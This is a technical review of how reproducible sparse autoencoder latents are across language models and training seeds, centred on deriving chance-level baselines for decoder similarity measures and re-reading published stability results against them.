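*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested whether latents in one model are related to each other in the same way as their counterparts in another, even if their directions differ between models. If the latents for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their counterparts should also be close in the other.

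They first paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose five strongest examples had no token in common, and pairs that reused a match. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained. Finally, they put the decoder directions of the paired latents in matching rows of two matrices and compared the matrices with RSA and with SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first discards directions with little variation.

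Their baseline pairs the same latents at random:

| Models and latents | Measure | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, all surviving pairs | SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, all surviving pairs | RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 228 latents about time | SVCCA | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 latents about emotions | SVCCA | 0.83 | 0.15 |

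The large gap shows that the pairing carries information. But a search and several filters selected the matched pairs for similarity, while the random pairs went through no such selection. In the rotation baseline, the rotated units go through the same search as the neurons.

The selection uses activations and the final score uses decoder directions, so selection doesn't guarantee a high score, but the two are linked. Suppose each SAE has several latents for the word "the" and several for "of", and latents for the same word have similar directions. Matching by activations puts the "the" latents of both models in the same rows, so the groups in the two matrices line up and the score rises. Random pairing doesn't line them up. The groups might come from the text alone, in which case two untrained models would have them too.

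The filters also affect the scores strongly. Dropping reused matches raised SVCCA for one pair of Pythia layers from 0.03 to 0.35. A stricter baseline would pair each latent with a random latent that shares one of its top-activating tokens. Lan and colleagues propose, as future work, a related test that would compare each group of latents about one topic with an equal number of correlated latents from the whole dictionary.

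*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of switching off a latent in one sparse autoencoder (SAE) carries over to its match in another. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, while none of the 4,608 randomly re-matched pairs did. The paper notes that this control changes only the matching, so it can't isolate an effect of what the decoders learned.

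A later version of Lan and colleagues' paper adds SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights in every layer except the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors. Compared with SAEs from the trained model, these SAEs scored very low on both measures, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that their method detects structure in the model's computation, beyond what the text alone provides.

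The result is weaker than it looks because it compares a trained model with an untrained one. As with image networks, two untrained models can match each other well while both differ from a trained one. The SAEs were also poor, having been trained on 100 million tokens instead of about 8 billion. Even two such SAEs, trained with different seeds on the same layer of the trained model, had an average SVCCA of only 0.376. The baseline for the 0.70 between the Gemma models would be the score between two untrained models after the same matching and filtering.

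### Rotation as an alignment step

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used rotation to align models rather than as a control. An SAE trained on one seed of Pythia-70m reconstructed another seed's activations less accurately than a constant. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best mapped the second model's activations onto the first's. After this rotation, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance, within 2.5 percentage points of its result on the model it was trained on.

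These activations come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. No non-linear function acts on each of its axes separately, so little in training pushes the axes to align across seeds. The result suggests that the two models arrange inputs in nearly the same way, but in different coordinates.

But some of that agreement may not come from training. Two sets of vectors with the same table of dot products differ only by a rotation, and wide untrained networks have nearly the same table. Fitting a rotation between untrained copies of Pythia-70m would show how much of the agreement depends on training.

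Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with this account. Before any rotation, the decoder directions of the SAEs from different seeds already had an average best-match cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann says that Bricken and colleagues also reported decoder cosines in the high 0.9s, but their 0.72 is a correlation between activations. If the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, one model's directions should be random relative to the other's, and in 512 dimensions the best match among several thousand random directions has a cosine of only about 0.2. Shared starting weights could explain the high values, because two SAEs that start with the same random directions and change little during training will match regardless of what their models have learned.

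## The chance level for two dictionaries of random directions

McCann's decoder cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 are surprising because random directions match much less closely. How closely random directions match depends only on the number of dimensions d, the number of directions m and the matching rule, so calculating this baseline requires no training.

### The cosine of two random directions

The cosine t between two unit vectors with uniformly random directions in d dimensions doesn't change when both are rotated together, so we can assume the first vector lies along the first axis. Then t is the first coordinate of the second vector. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry have the same mean, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768.

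The full distribution comes from slicing the sphere. All vectors with first coordinate t form a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − t²), and the size of that slice gives the density

f(t) = C (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), with C = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In three dimensions the exponent is 0 and every cosine is equally likely. In hundreds of dimensions the density is very close to a narrow bell curve around 0.

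*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the same distribution for text embeddings and treats a cosine more than three standard deviations from zero as significant, which is a cutoff of 0.108 in 768 dimensions. That cutoff is reasonable for one pair of directions chosen in advance, but not for the best match in a dictionary, because the best match among thousands of random directions nearly always exceeds 0.108.

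### The best of m random directions

MMCS compares each latent with all m directions in the other dictionary and keeps the highest cosine. If the directions are random, these are m independent draws from f. For large d, f(t) falls off roughly like e^(−dt²/2), so a first guess puts the largest draw where m · e^(−dt²/2) has dropped to 1:

t ≈ √(2 ln m / d)

For d = 768 and m = 16,384, this gives 0.159, which is too high. The probability of exceeding t is smaller than e^(−dt²/2) by a factor of roughly t√(2πd), so on average only about 0.08 of the 16,384 cosines are above 0.159, not one. The standard correction for the largest of m normal draws, with L = ln m, is

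E[max] ≈ (1/√d) · [√(2L) − (ln L + 1.38) / (2√(2L))]

where 1.38 is ln 4π minus twice Euler's constant. In the example, √(2L) is 4.41 and the correction is 0.41, so the estimate is 4.00/27.7 = 0.144.

The exact value takes one numerical integration. Let F(t) be the probability that a single cosine is below t, and let f(t) be its density. All m cosines are below t with probability F(t)^m, so the largest has density m f(t) F(t)^(m−1). Multiplying this density by t and integrating gives an expected largest cosine of 0.143. Every latent has the same expected best match, so 0.143 is also the expected MMCS.

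With absolute cosines, a direction can match by pointing either the same way or the opposite way. This has nearly the same effect as doubling m, and the chance level becomes 0.15. The exact values for signed cosines are:

| Dimensions d | m = 1,024 | m = 4,096 | m = 16,384 | m = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.283 | 0.314 | 0.342 | 0.368 |
| 512 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.174 | 0.188 |
| 768 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.154 |
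| 2,048 | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| 4,096 | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.067 |

The chance level rises slowly with m, because the logarithm is under a square root, and falls quickly with d. At d = 768, doubling a dictionary of 16,384 directions adds only 0.006 to the chance level, while doubling the number of dimensions divides it by about 1.4. An MMCS of 0.35 is therefore at chance level for a large dictionary on a toy transformer with 128 dimensions, but well above it for a dictionary on a full-sized language model.

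Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the baseline the same way, from the order statistics of inner products between random unit vectors. The predictions were within 0.03% of simulated baselines for dimensions from 128 to 1,024, so simulation adds little. For a small transformer with 128 dimensions, Liu reports an MMCS that levels off at 0.73 after long training, or 2.44 times the random baseline. This implies a baseline of 0.30, which is what the integral gives for about 2,000 directions.

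Such ratios depend strongly on the baseline, so the chance-corrected score, (0.73 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.61, is easier to compare across models.

Averaging over 16,384 latents removes almost all the noise, so a random dictionary's MMCS varies by only a few ten-thousandths from draw to draw. If two trained dictionaries scored 0.150, compared with a chance level of 0.143, the difference would be statistically significant on any test, but the dictionaries would still have almost nothing in common.

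### One-to-one matching

PW-MCC has a slightly lower chance level because it can match each direction only once. In a random dictionary of m directions, the probability that a given direction is not the best match for any latent in the other dictionary is (1 − 1/m)^m, or about 37%. A one-to-one pairing has to use those directions too, so at least 37% of latents are paired with a direction that isn't their best match.

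Matching a latent to its second-best candidate instead of its best lowers the cosine only slightly, because the best few candidates are nearly tied. With d = 768 and m = 16,384, the second-best cosine is on average only 0.009 below the best. A greedy matching, which pairs each latent in turn with the best direction still available, gives a bound on the average loss across all latents. That loss is only about 0.009, even though the number of available directions falls from 16,384 for the first latent to one for the last. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best overall pairing, so its average loss is no larger. The one-to-one chance level is therefore between 0.134 and 0.143 for signed cosines, and about 0.006 higher for the absolute cosines that PW-MCC uses.

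*PhysSAE* measured a one-to-one score of 0.255, using signed cosines, between two random dictionaries of 512 directions in 128 dimensions. The formula for the best match with reuse gives 0.266, so forbidding reuse lowered the score by about 0.01.

The trained SAEs in the same study scored only 0.265 to 0.270 across seeds, a chance-corrected score of at most 0.02. Yet on average, a latent's activations had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 with those of its best match in another seed. A decoder score near chance therefore doesn't prove that the latents are unrelated. The SAEs may still have found different features, since the chance level of these correlations could be high for smooth functions of two coordinates.

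The two rules give similar averages in trained dictionaries too, and Paulo and Belrose found that both averages fell as they added latents. Chance can't explain this fall, because adding latents raises the averages expected from random directions.

Because the two rules have different chance levels, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports each score against a random-dictionary baseline for the same measure. In SAEs with a limited training budget, decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of its baseline when reconstruction error seemed to have converged.

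### The shared fraction at 0.7

The chance level for the shared fraction is effectively zero in any full-sized model. With d = 768 and m = 16,384, the probability that a random direction has a match with cosine above 0.7 is about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The highest cosine among all 268 million pairs averages only 0.21. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives the limiting laws for such extremes, stated in terms of the smallest angle among many random vectors.

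*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* confirmed this with a more realistic control, randomly rotating a whole trained dictionary of 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions. The rotation preserves all angles between its directions, including any clusters of similar latents, but breaks the correspondence with the dictionary from the other seed. After the rotation, no pair between the two dictionaries reached 0.7.

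Correcting a shared fraction for random directions therefore leaves it unchanged. A single match above 0.7 is also enough to beat this baseline, so beating it is a weak result.

Lowering the threshold to the chance level would not help much. In 512 dimensions, the best match among 8,192 random directions exceeds 0.19 only 5% of the time, so a cosine of 0.2 would count as significant. But at that cosine, each vector accounts for only 4% of the other's squared length, so calling them the same feature would be hard to justify.

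In small toy models, by contrast, random directions often pass at 0.7:

| Dimensions d | Directions m | Random directions with a match above 0.7, signed | Same, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 25% | 44% |
| 16 | 64 | 5.5% | 11% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 128 | 8,192 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

The first row uses the same sizes as a synthetic test by Song and colleagues. They generated data from 16 known directions in 8 dimensions, trained SAEs with 16 latents on it, and matched the learned directions one to one with the true ones by absolute cosine. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard SAEs scored 0.63.

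Random directions of this size have an average best match of 0.68 if matches may repeat, and about 0.58 if latents are matched in turn without reuse. The one-to-one chance level is somewhere between the two. The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is therefore about what random directions would have scored, and its peak of 0.72 earlier in training was not far above that, so it may have recovered almost nothing. With a baseline of 0.63, the TopK SAE's corrected score would be (0.97 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63) = 0.92, which means it recovered nearly everything. The difference between the two kinds of SAE is thus larger than it appears from the raw scores.

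### Two peaks in one histogram

The chance level also explains a pattern in some early SAEs with 256 to 8,192 latents, trained on a 128-unit layer of a small transformer. When researchers compared the dictionary with 1,024 latents to the one with 8,192, the best-match cosines formed two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3.

The lower peak, near 0.3, is where we would expect latents with no counterpart in the other dictionary to fall. For random directions in 128 dimensions, the best match averages 0.28 among 1,024 directions and 0.33 among 8,192, and individual latents vary around that average by only about 0.03.

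The researchers checked this by repeating the comparison with Gaussian dictionaries of the same sizes. Below 0.5, the learned and random histograms were nearly identical. Doubling the number of random directions searched changed the histogram more than replacing the learned dictionaries with random ones did. That doubling raises the average by only about 0.014, so the latents in the lower peak were probably within about 0.014 of chance.

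This doesn't show why those latents had no counterpart. They could be latents that never activate and have kept their random starting directions, which would explain the close fit. They could also have fitted noise, or they could represent something real that the other SAE didn't find.

An average hides the difference between latents that match and latents that don't. Suppose a quarter of the latents match perfectly and the rest are at a chance level of 0.33. The MMCS is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.50, which suggests moderate similarity throughout the dictionary even though no latent has a similarity near 0.50. The chance-corrected score is (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.25, which is the share of latents that match. The corrected score gives this share only if the matched latents are near 1 and the others are near chance, so it is worth looking at the histogram before relying on any average.

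The upper peak also held a smaller share of the latents in larger dictionaries, falling from more than 90% in the smallest to less than 25% in the one with 4,096 latents. The number of well-matched latents still rose, from over 230 to perhaps 1,000, so the larger dictionaries contained more recurring directions, but the number that didn't recur grew even more.

### Random directions that follow the data

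Uniformly random directions may be too easy to beat, because real activations favour some directions over others.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) raised this objection in a different setting. Researchers had measured how much a model's output changes when they push its activations in various directions, with uniformly random directions as the baseline. The study proposed instead to generate random activations with the covariance of real ones and to push along the difference between two of them. The same idea gives a stricter baseline for dictionaries:

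1. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the activations.
2. Draw m vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ, and scale each to length 1.
3. Draw a second dictionary in the same way.
4. Compute MMCS or PW-MCC between the two.

The dot product of two such vectors, before scaling, has variance tr(Σ²), and the product of their squared lengths is about (tr Σ)². The variance of their cosine is therefore roughly tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² instead of 1/d. This is 1 divided by the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the variance effectively occupies. As a first approximation, one can replace d with the participation ratio in the earlier formula. If activations in 768 dimensions have a participation ratio of 100, the chance level for 16,384 directions rises from 0.14 to about 0.38.

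Low participation ratios are common. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) found them even in image encoders trained with a penalty meant to spread variance evenly over all directions.

In language models, a baseline of covariance-matched random directions can be far too strict. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along a single direction. The cause is a few enormous activation values, often at the start of the text. In GPT-2, that direction holds 97% of the variance. If the other 3% is spread evenly, a typical covariance-matched direction has a squared cosine of 0.94 with the dominant direction, and about 86% of such directions would have a match above 0.7 just because they all point along the same line.

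The learned latents are not distributed like activations. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs on GPT-2, about 99% of active latents had a squared cosine below 0.01 with the dominant direction. In GPT-2 and four similar models, 47% to 63% of latents had a match above 0.7 in another seed, compared with 86% of covariance-matched random directions. This doesn't mean that the SAEs agree less than chance, because the baseline assumes that latents have the same distribution as activations.

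*PhysSAE* is another example. The activations in its 128-dimensional layers effectively occupy only 2.7 to 5.5 dimensions. Random directions confined to five dimensions would have an average best match of about 0.95 among 512 candidates, compared with 0.27 for the trained dictionaries. The decoder directions must therefore extend far outside the region that the activations occupy. This may be because the directions start out random in all 128 dimensions and many latents are active at once, so the directions' unneeded components can cancel each other out instead of disappearing.

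A better baseline would match the spread of the actual decoder directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread for SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2, using effective rank, an entropy-based measure similar to the participation ratio. Latents that reappeared in almost every seed had an effective rank of about 80% of the 768 dimensions, and latents that reappeared in almost none had 59% to 65%. Replacing d with these effective ranks gives chance levels of about 0.16 and 0.18 respectively. Both are slightly above the 0.14 for uniform directions and far below 0.7.

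When one direction dominates the activations, a researcher can also remove it before computing the covariance. Leaving out the first token may be enough, depending on the model. Delisle and Tan found that this cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

A cruder version of the same control restricts random directions to the leading principal components. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses the eight largest components in one of its baselines for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. This baseline is sensible for testing one vector but too strict for comparing dictionaries, because the average best match among 16,384 random directions in eight dimensions is already about 0.95.

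Random directions with matched covariance still differ from a learned dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that random vectors imitate language-model activations poorly, and cites work that had to match both the sparsity of the latents and the cosine similarities between them to imitate real activations. Rotating a trained dictionary preserves those similarities but loses its alignment with the data, while covariance matching keeps the alignment but loses the similarities. Reporting both baselines would take little extra work.

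The stricter baseline also removes some of what the model learned, because the covariance of the activations is partly a product of training. The corrected score therefore measures how far two SAEs agree on particular directions beyond the general shape of the activations, not how much of their agreement is due to the model's training. A dictionary that scores near chance may still be useful, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with frozen random decoders can do well on standard metrics.

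### Dead latents

Some latents never activate after training. These dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, but they still have decoder directions, so they count in the average. If they keep their random starting directions, their best matches are at chance. With a dead fraction q, a chance level c and an average of s among live latents, the observed score is

q·c + (1 − q)·s

and the chance-corrected score is exactly (1 − q) times what it would be for the live latents alone.

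Dead latents can change the score substantially. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 69.3% of latents were dead in its SAEs with 256 active latents per input. The chance level for its 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions is 0.167. If the live latents had an average best match of 0.60 and the dead ones matched at chance, the whole dictionary would score 0.30. Its corrected score would be 0.16, compared with 0.52 for the live latents alone. If both SAEs had started from the same weights, each dead latent would match its counterpart perfectly and the uncorrected score would be 0.88.

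Dead latents lower the shared fraction in the same way. In those SAEs, 3.4% of all latents were stable across seeds, compared with about 16% of the latents that activated at least 100 times on 1.3 million held-out tokens. The SAEs with 64 active latents per input had hardly any dead latents, and about 64% of their latents were stable, so dead latents explain only part of the gap.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a latent as alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1. This works when unused weights shrink to nothing during training, as many did in that paper. But many SAEs start with identical encoder and decoder directions, so without this shrinkage, a latent that has never activated could keep a cosine near 1 and count as alive. Counting activations on held-out text avoids this problem.

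The baseline should be computed with the dictionary size that remains after dead latents are removed. Going from 8,192 directions to the roughly 2,500 live ones lowers the chance level only from 0.167 to 0.154, so this adjustment matters much less than removing the dead latents from the observed average.

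## Stability of sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

Researchers who use SAE latents to describe a model usually train one SAE, so it matters how many of its latents would recur in a second training run. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents recur under a new seed in the largest model they tested. Song and colleagues seem to contradict this, reporting an average match of about 0.80 and concluding that high consistency is achievable. Random directions explain neither figure, because for dictionaries of these sizes the average match between them is 0.15 or lower, and practically no match exceeds 0.7.

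### Shared latents and orphans

Paulo and Belrose began with two SAEs of 32,768 latents each, trained on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of one SAE with those of the other, one to one, first by encoder direction and again by decoder direction.

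The matched cosines formed two peaks, one at high values and one at low values. They were usually high for latents that had the same counterpart in both pairings and low for the others. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if it has a close match in both the encoder and the decoder, and call it an orphan otherwise. By this strict definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The 30% figure comes from SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, where random directions have an average best match of only about 0.07.

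They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total. About 35% of latents still appeared in only one of the nine. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that approaches zero. Some latents might therefore never recur, although nine seeds are few to extrapolate from.

Orphans can be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each latent, then scored how well the explanation predicted which texts activate it. The average score was 0.72. One orphan, which responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87, even though its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10, lower than the 0.15 that a random direction's best match would average. Shared latents tended to have better explanations, but a single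 SAE evidently misses some features that people can understand.

### An average match of 0.80

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each. They tried six sparsity settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their figures are best cases. They don't report a random-dictionary baseline in the main text or the appendices. The corrected scores below use calculated chance levels of 0.15 for Pythia and 0.09 for Gemma.

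| Type of SAE | Pythia, PW-MCC | Pythia, corrected | Gemma, PW-MCC | Gemma, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch, rather than the number for each input. A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly it activates. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The standard SAE uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the activations.

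Correcting for a baseline of 0.15 lowers the rounded headline figure from 0.80 to (0.80 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15) = 0.76, so the finding still holds. The correction lowers low scores more than high ones. On Pythia, it widens the gap between the TopK and standard SAEs from 0.34 to 0.41.

Common latents match much more closely across seeds than rare ones, which the overall average doesn't show. In the TopK SAE on Pythia, matched latents that activate at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, and those that activate more than about 27,000 times had 0.96. The chance level is the same for all these latents, so the corrected averages range from 0.43 to 0.96. These two groups contain only 127 and 33 latents, and most latents are in the middle group, which had an average of 0.84.

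Part of this trend may come from how Song and colleagues group the pairs, which is by the lower of the two latents' activation frequencies. If the algorithm pairs a common latent with an unrelated rare one, the bad match counts as a rare pair and lowers the average for rare latents. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gerasimov and colleagues used each latent's own frequency and still found that latents that recur in almost every seed activate on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for latents that recur in almost none.

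Song and colleagues also tested whether similar directions have similar meanings. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent from the ten passages that activated it most, and rated how similar the two explanations of a matched pair were. Each rating below is an average over 20 pairs:

| Cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Similarity of explanations, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
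| 0.11 to 0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

The chance level of 0.15 falls in the second row, so about 2 out of 10 is a reasonable baseline for the rating. Correcting the last row's 8.3 for this baseline gives (8.3 − 2.2)/(10 − 2.2) = 0.78. The fourth row is more useful for choosing a threshold. Its cosines are two to four times the chance level, and two random directions could not plausibly reach most of them, yet the two latents' explanations usually describe different things. There are exceptions, such as a pair whose latents both respond to the word "yellow".

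### How 30% and 0.80 can both be right

The first figure counts latents above a threshold and the second averages all the cosines, so each only loosely constrains the other. Suppose the PW-MCC is 0.80. If a share p of the latents matched perfectly and all the others scored just under 0.7, the average would be about p + 0.7(1 − p), which equals 0.80 when p is one third. An average of 0.80 therefore guarantees only that at least a third of the decoder directions pass the threshold, though all of them could.

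With a shared fraction of 30%, the average can range from about 0.26, if the shared latents score 0.7 and the rest match at Llama's chance level of 0.07, to about 0.79, if the shared latents match perfectly and the rest score just under 0.7.

The counts in the table above imply that between 54% and 83% of the TopK SAE's pairs on Pythia pass at 0.7. The share can't be higher because only 83% of pairs are above 0.58. It can't be lower because the average could not then reach 0.82, given how many pairs are in the lower rows. These bounds are calculations and apply only to decoder directions.

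Even the lower bound is above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in the same model. Their definition is stricter because it includes the encoder. Their SAEs also had twice as many latents and used a different part of the network. In their experiments, the shared fraction fell when SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once. Song and colleagues' best TopK setting on Pythia allowed 20 active latents, the lowest number they tried.

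The effect of dictionary size may not generalize across models and layers. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on several layers and models. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other seeds contain a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do. In layer 4 of GPT-2, going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share from 22% to 9%, but in layer 7 of Pythia-160M, going from 32,768 to 65,536 raised it from 10% to 47%.

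### The disagreement about TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that standard and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty share more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues, however, ranked TopK as the most consistent across seeds and the standard SAE as the least. Chance can't explain the difference, because dictionaries of equal size have the same chance level whatever the architecture.

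Gerasimov and colleagues provide a third comparison, using SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Standard | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
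| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

This agrees with Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues describe it as a trade-off because, at a similar number of active latents, the standard SAE is more stable but reconstructs less well. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain its greater stability. The second and third rows have nearly the same explained variance, and the standard SAE is still clearly more stable, although it uses almost three times as many latents per input.

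Latents that rarely or never activate are the most likely reason for Song and colleagues' opposite result. Their standard SAE on Pythia had many of these, and the average includes them all. If its live latents matched as well as those of the TopK SAE and its dead ones matched at chance, about half the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the score down to 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains dead latents, and used twice as many training tokens. Song and colleagues' results also suggest that the ranking depends on the details of training, since JumpReLU scored close to the standard SAE on Pythia but level with BatchTopK on Gemma. Comparing only live latents, at equal explained variance, would be a fairer test.

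Song and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to be stable across seeds. Suppose an SAE can decode any combination of k latents and encode the result back to the same combination. Then no two combinations can produce the same activation vector, because the encoder maps each vector to only one combination. Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved that two dictionaries with this property must be identical, up to order and scale, if both perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples.

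The theorem's condition is hard to meet because of the number of examples it assumes, which is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16 latents with 3 active, this is 940,800 examples, while Song and colleagues' toy experiment had 50,000. For 16,384 latents with 20 active, it is more than 10¹³⁰. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so TopK SAEs may match well without meeting it, but the theorem doesn't explain the 0.80. Song and colleagues describe their results on language models as empirical evidence, not a guarantee.

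### Synthetic tests near the chance level

The synthetic evidence for TopK also needs a baseline. In Song and colleagues' smallest test, with 16 latents in 8 dimensions, only the TopK SAE clearly beat the calculated chance level. The published training curves may conflict with that calculation, because their vertical axes extend down to about 0.4, while random dictionaries should score at least 0.58. Scores could fall that low if directions bunch together early in training, because a one-to-one matching needs them to be spread out.

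Chance matters more in a second test, which has 800 true directions in 20 dimensions and a TopK SAE with only 80 latents. With so many true directions in so few dimensions, any direction is close to one of them. Numerical integration of the cosine distribution gives an average cosine of about 0.67 between 80 random latents and their matched true directions. The trained latents averaged 0.74, which looks high, but the corrected score is only about 0.2.

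The same SAEs scored between 0.62 and 0.67 against each other, depending on how the true directions were grouped. The chance level for that comparison is between 0.49 and 0.56, so the corrected scores are between 0.13 and 0.34. Song and colleagues use these experiments to argue that PW-MCC tracks how well an SAE recovers the true directions. The two scores would move together to some extent even if the SAEs had learned nothing, since both have a high chance level in so few dimensions.

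Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran a synthetic test in 768 dimensions, where the chance level is low. They generated a million activations from dictionaries of different sizes, with an average of 60 active directions per activation, then matched the learned directions one-to-one with the true ones and compared them. The chance levels and corrected scores are calculated.

| True directions | Chance | Standard | TopK | Standard, corrected | TopK, corrected |
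|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 9,216 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 12,288 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Both types of SAE recover almost all of the true directions with the smallest dictionary, but the TopK SAE learns almost nothing about them with the largest. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to the setting is why earlier synthetic studies reported both success and failure.

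The two tests also generate their data differently. In Song and colleagues' toy data, every example has the same number of active directions, as TopK assumes. Choi and colleagues activate each direction independently, so the number varies around 60 while the SAE always uses 60. That mismatch may hurt TopK, but it can't be the main cause of the collapse, because it is also present in the first row.

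### Reconstruction settles before the directions do

An SAE's reconstruction error can stop improving long before its dictionary becomes reproducible. Liu tracked both while training SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds still matched no better than random ones. Their MMCS then rose for more than 1,000 epochs towards its final 0.73.

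Liu checked the result on larger models, with SAEs on layer 21 of Pythia-410M. The dictionaries had between 1.3 and 10 times as many latents as the activations have effective dimensions. With enough training, all of them reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline. SAEs had seemed unstable above a certain dictionary size, but this apparent limit disappeared with longer training.

Those ratios are higher than the small transformer's 2.44, but the agreement is weaker. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so the largest dictionary can have at most 10,240 latents, with a chance level of about 0.12. A score 4.7 times that high is at most 0.57, and the corrected score is at most 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the small transformer. The small transformer's ratio is lower only because its 128 dimensions give it a much higher baseline.

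A study that has appeared under two titles, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* and *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that more training raised decoder similarity from near chance, but that measures of whether the latents activate on the same inputs and have the same effects lagged behind.

The study also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent, which affects the error bars. Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs give 36 pairs, but each SAE appears in eight of them, so one unusual run would shift all eight. The 36 pairs therefore contain much less information than 36 independent comparisons would.

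Training longer doesn't remove all the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget of their main TopK setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly.

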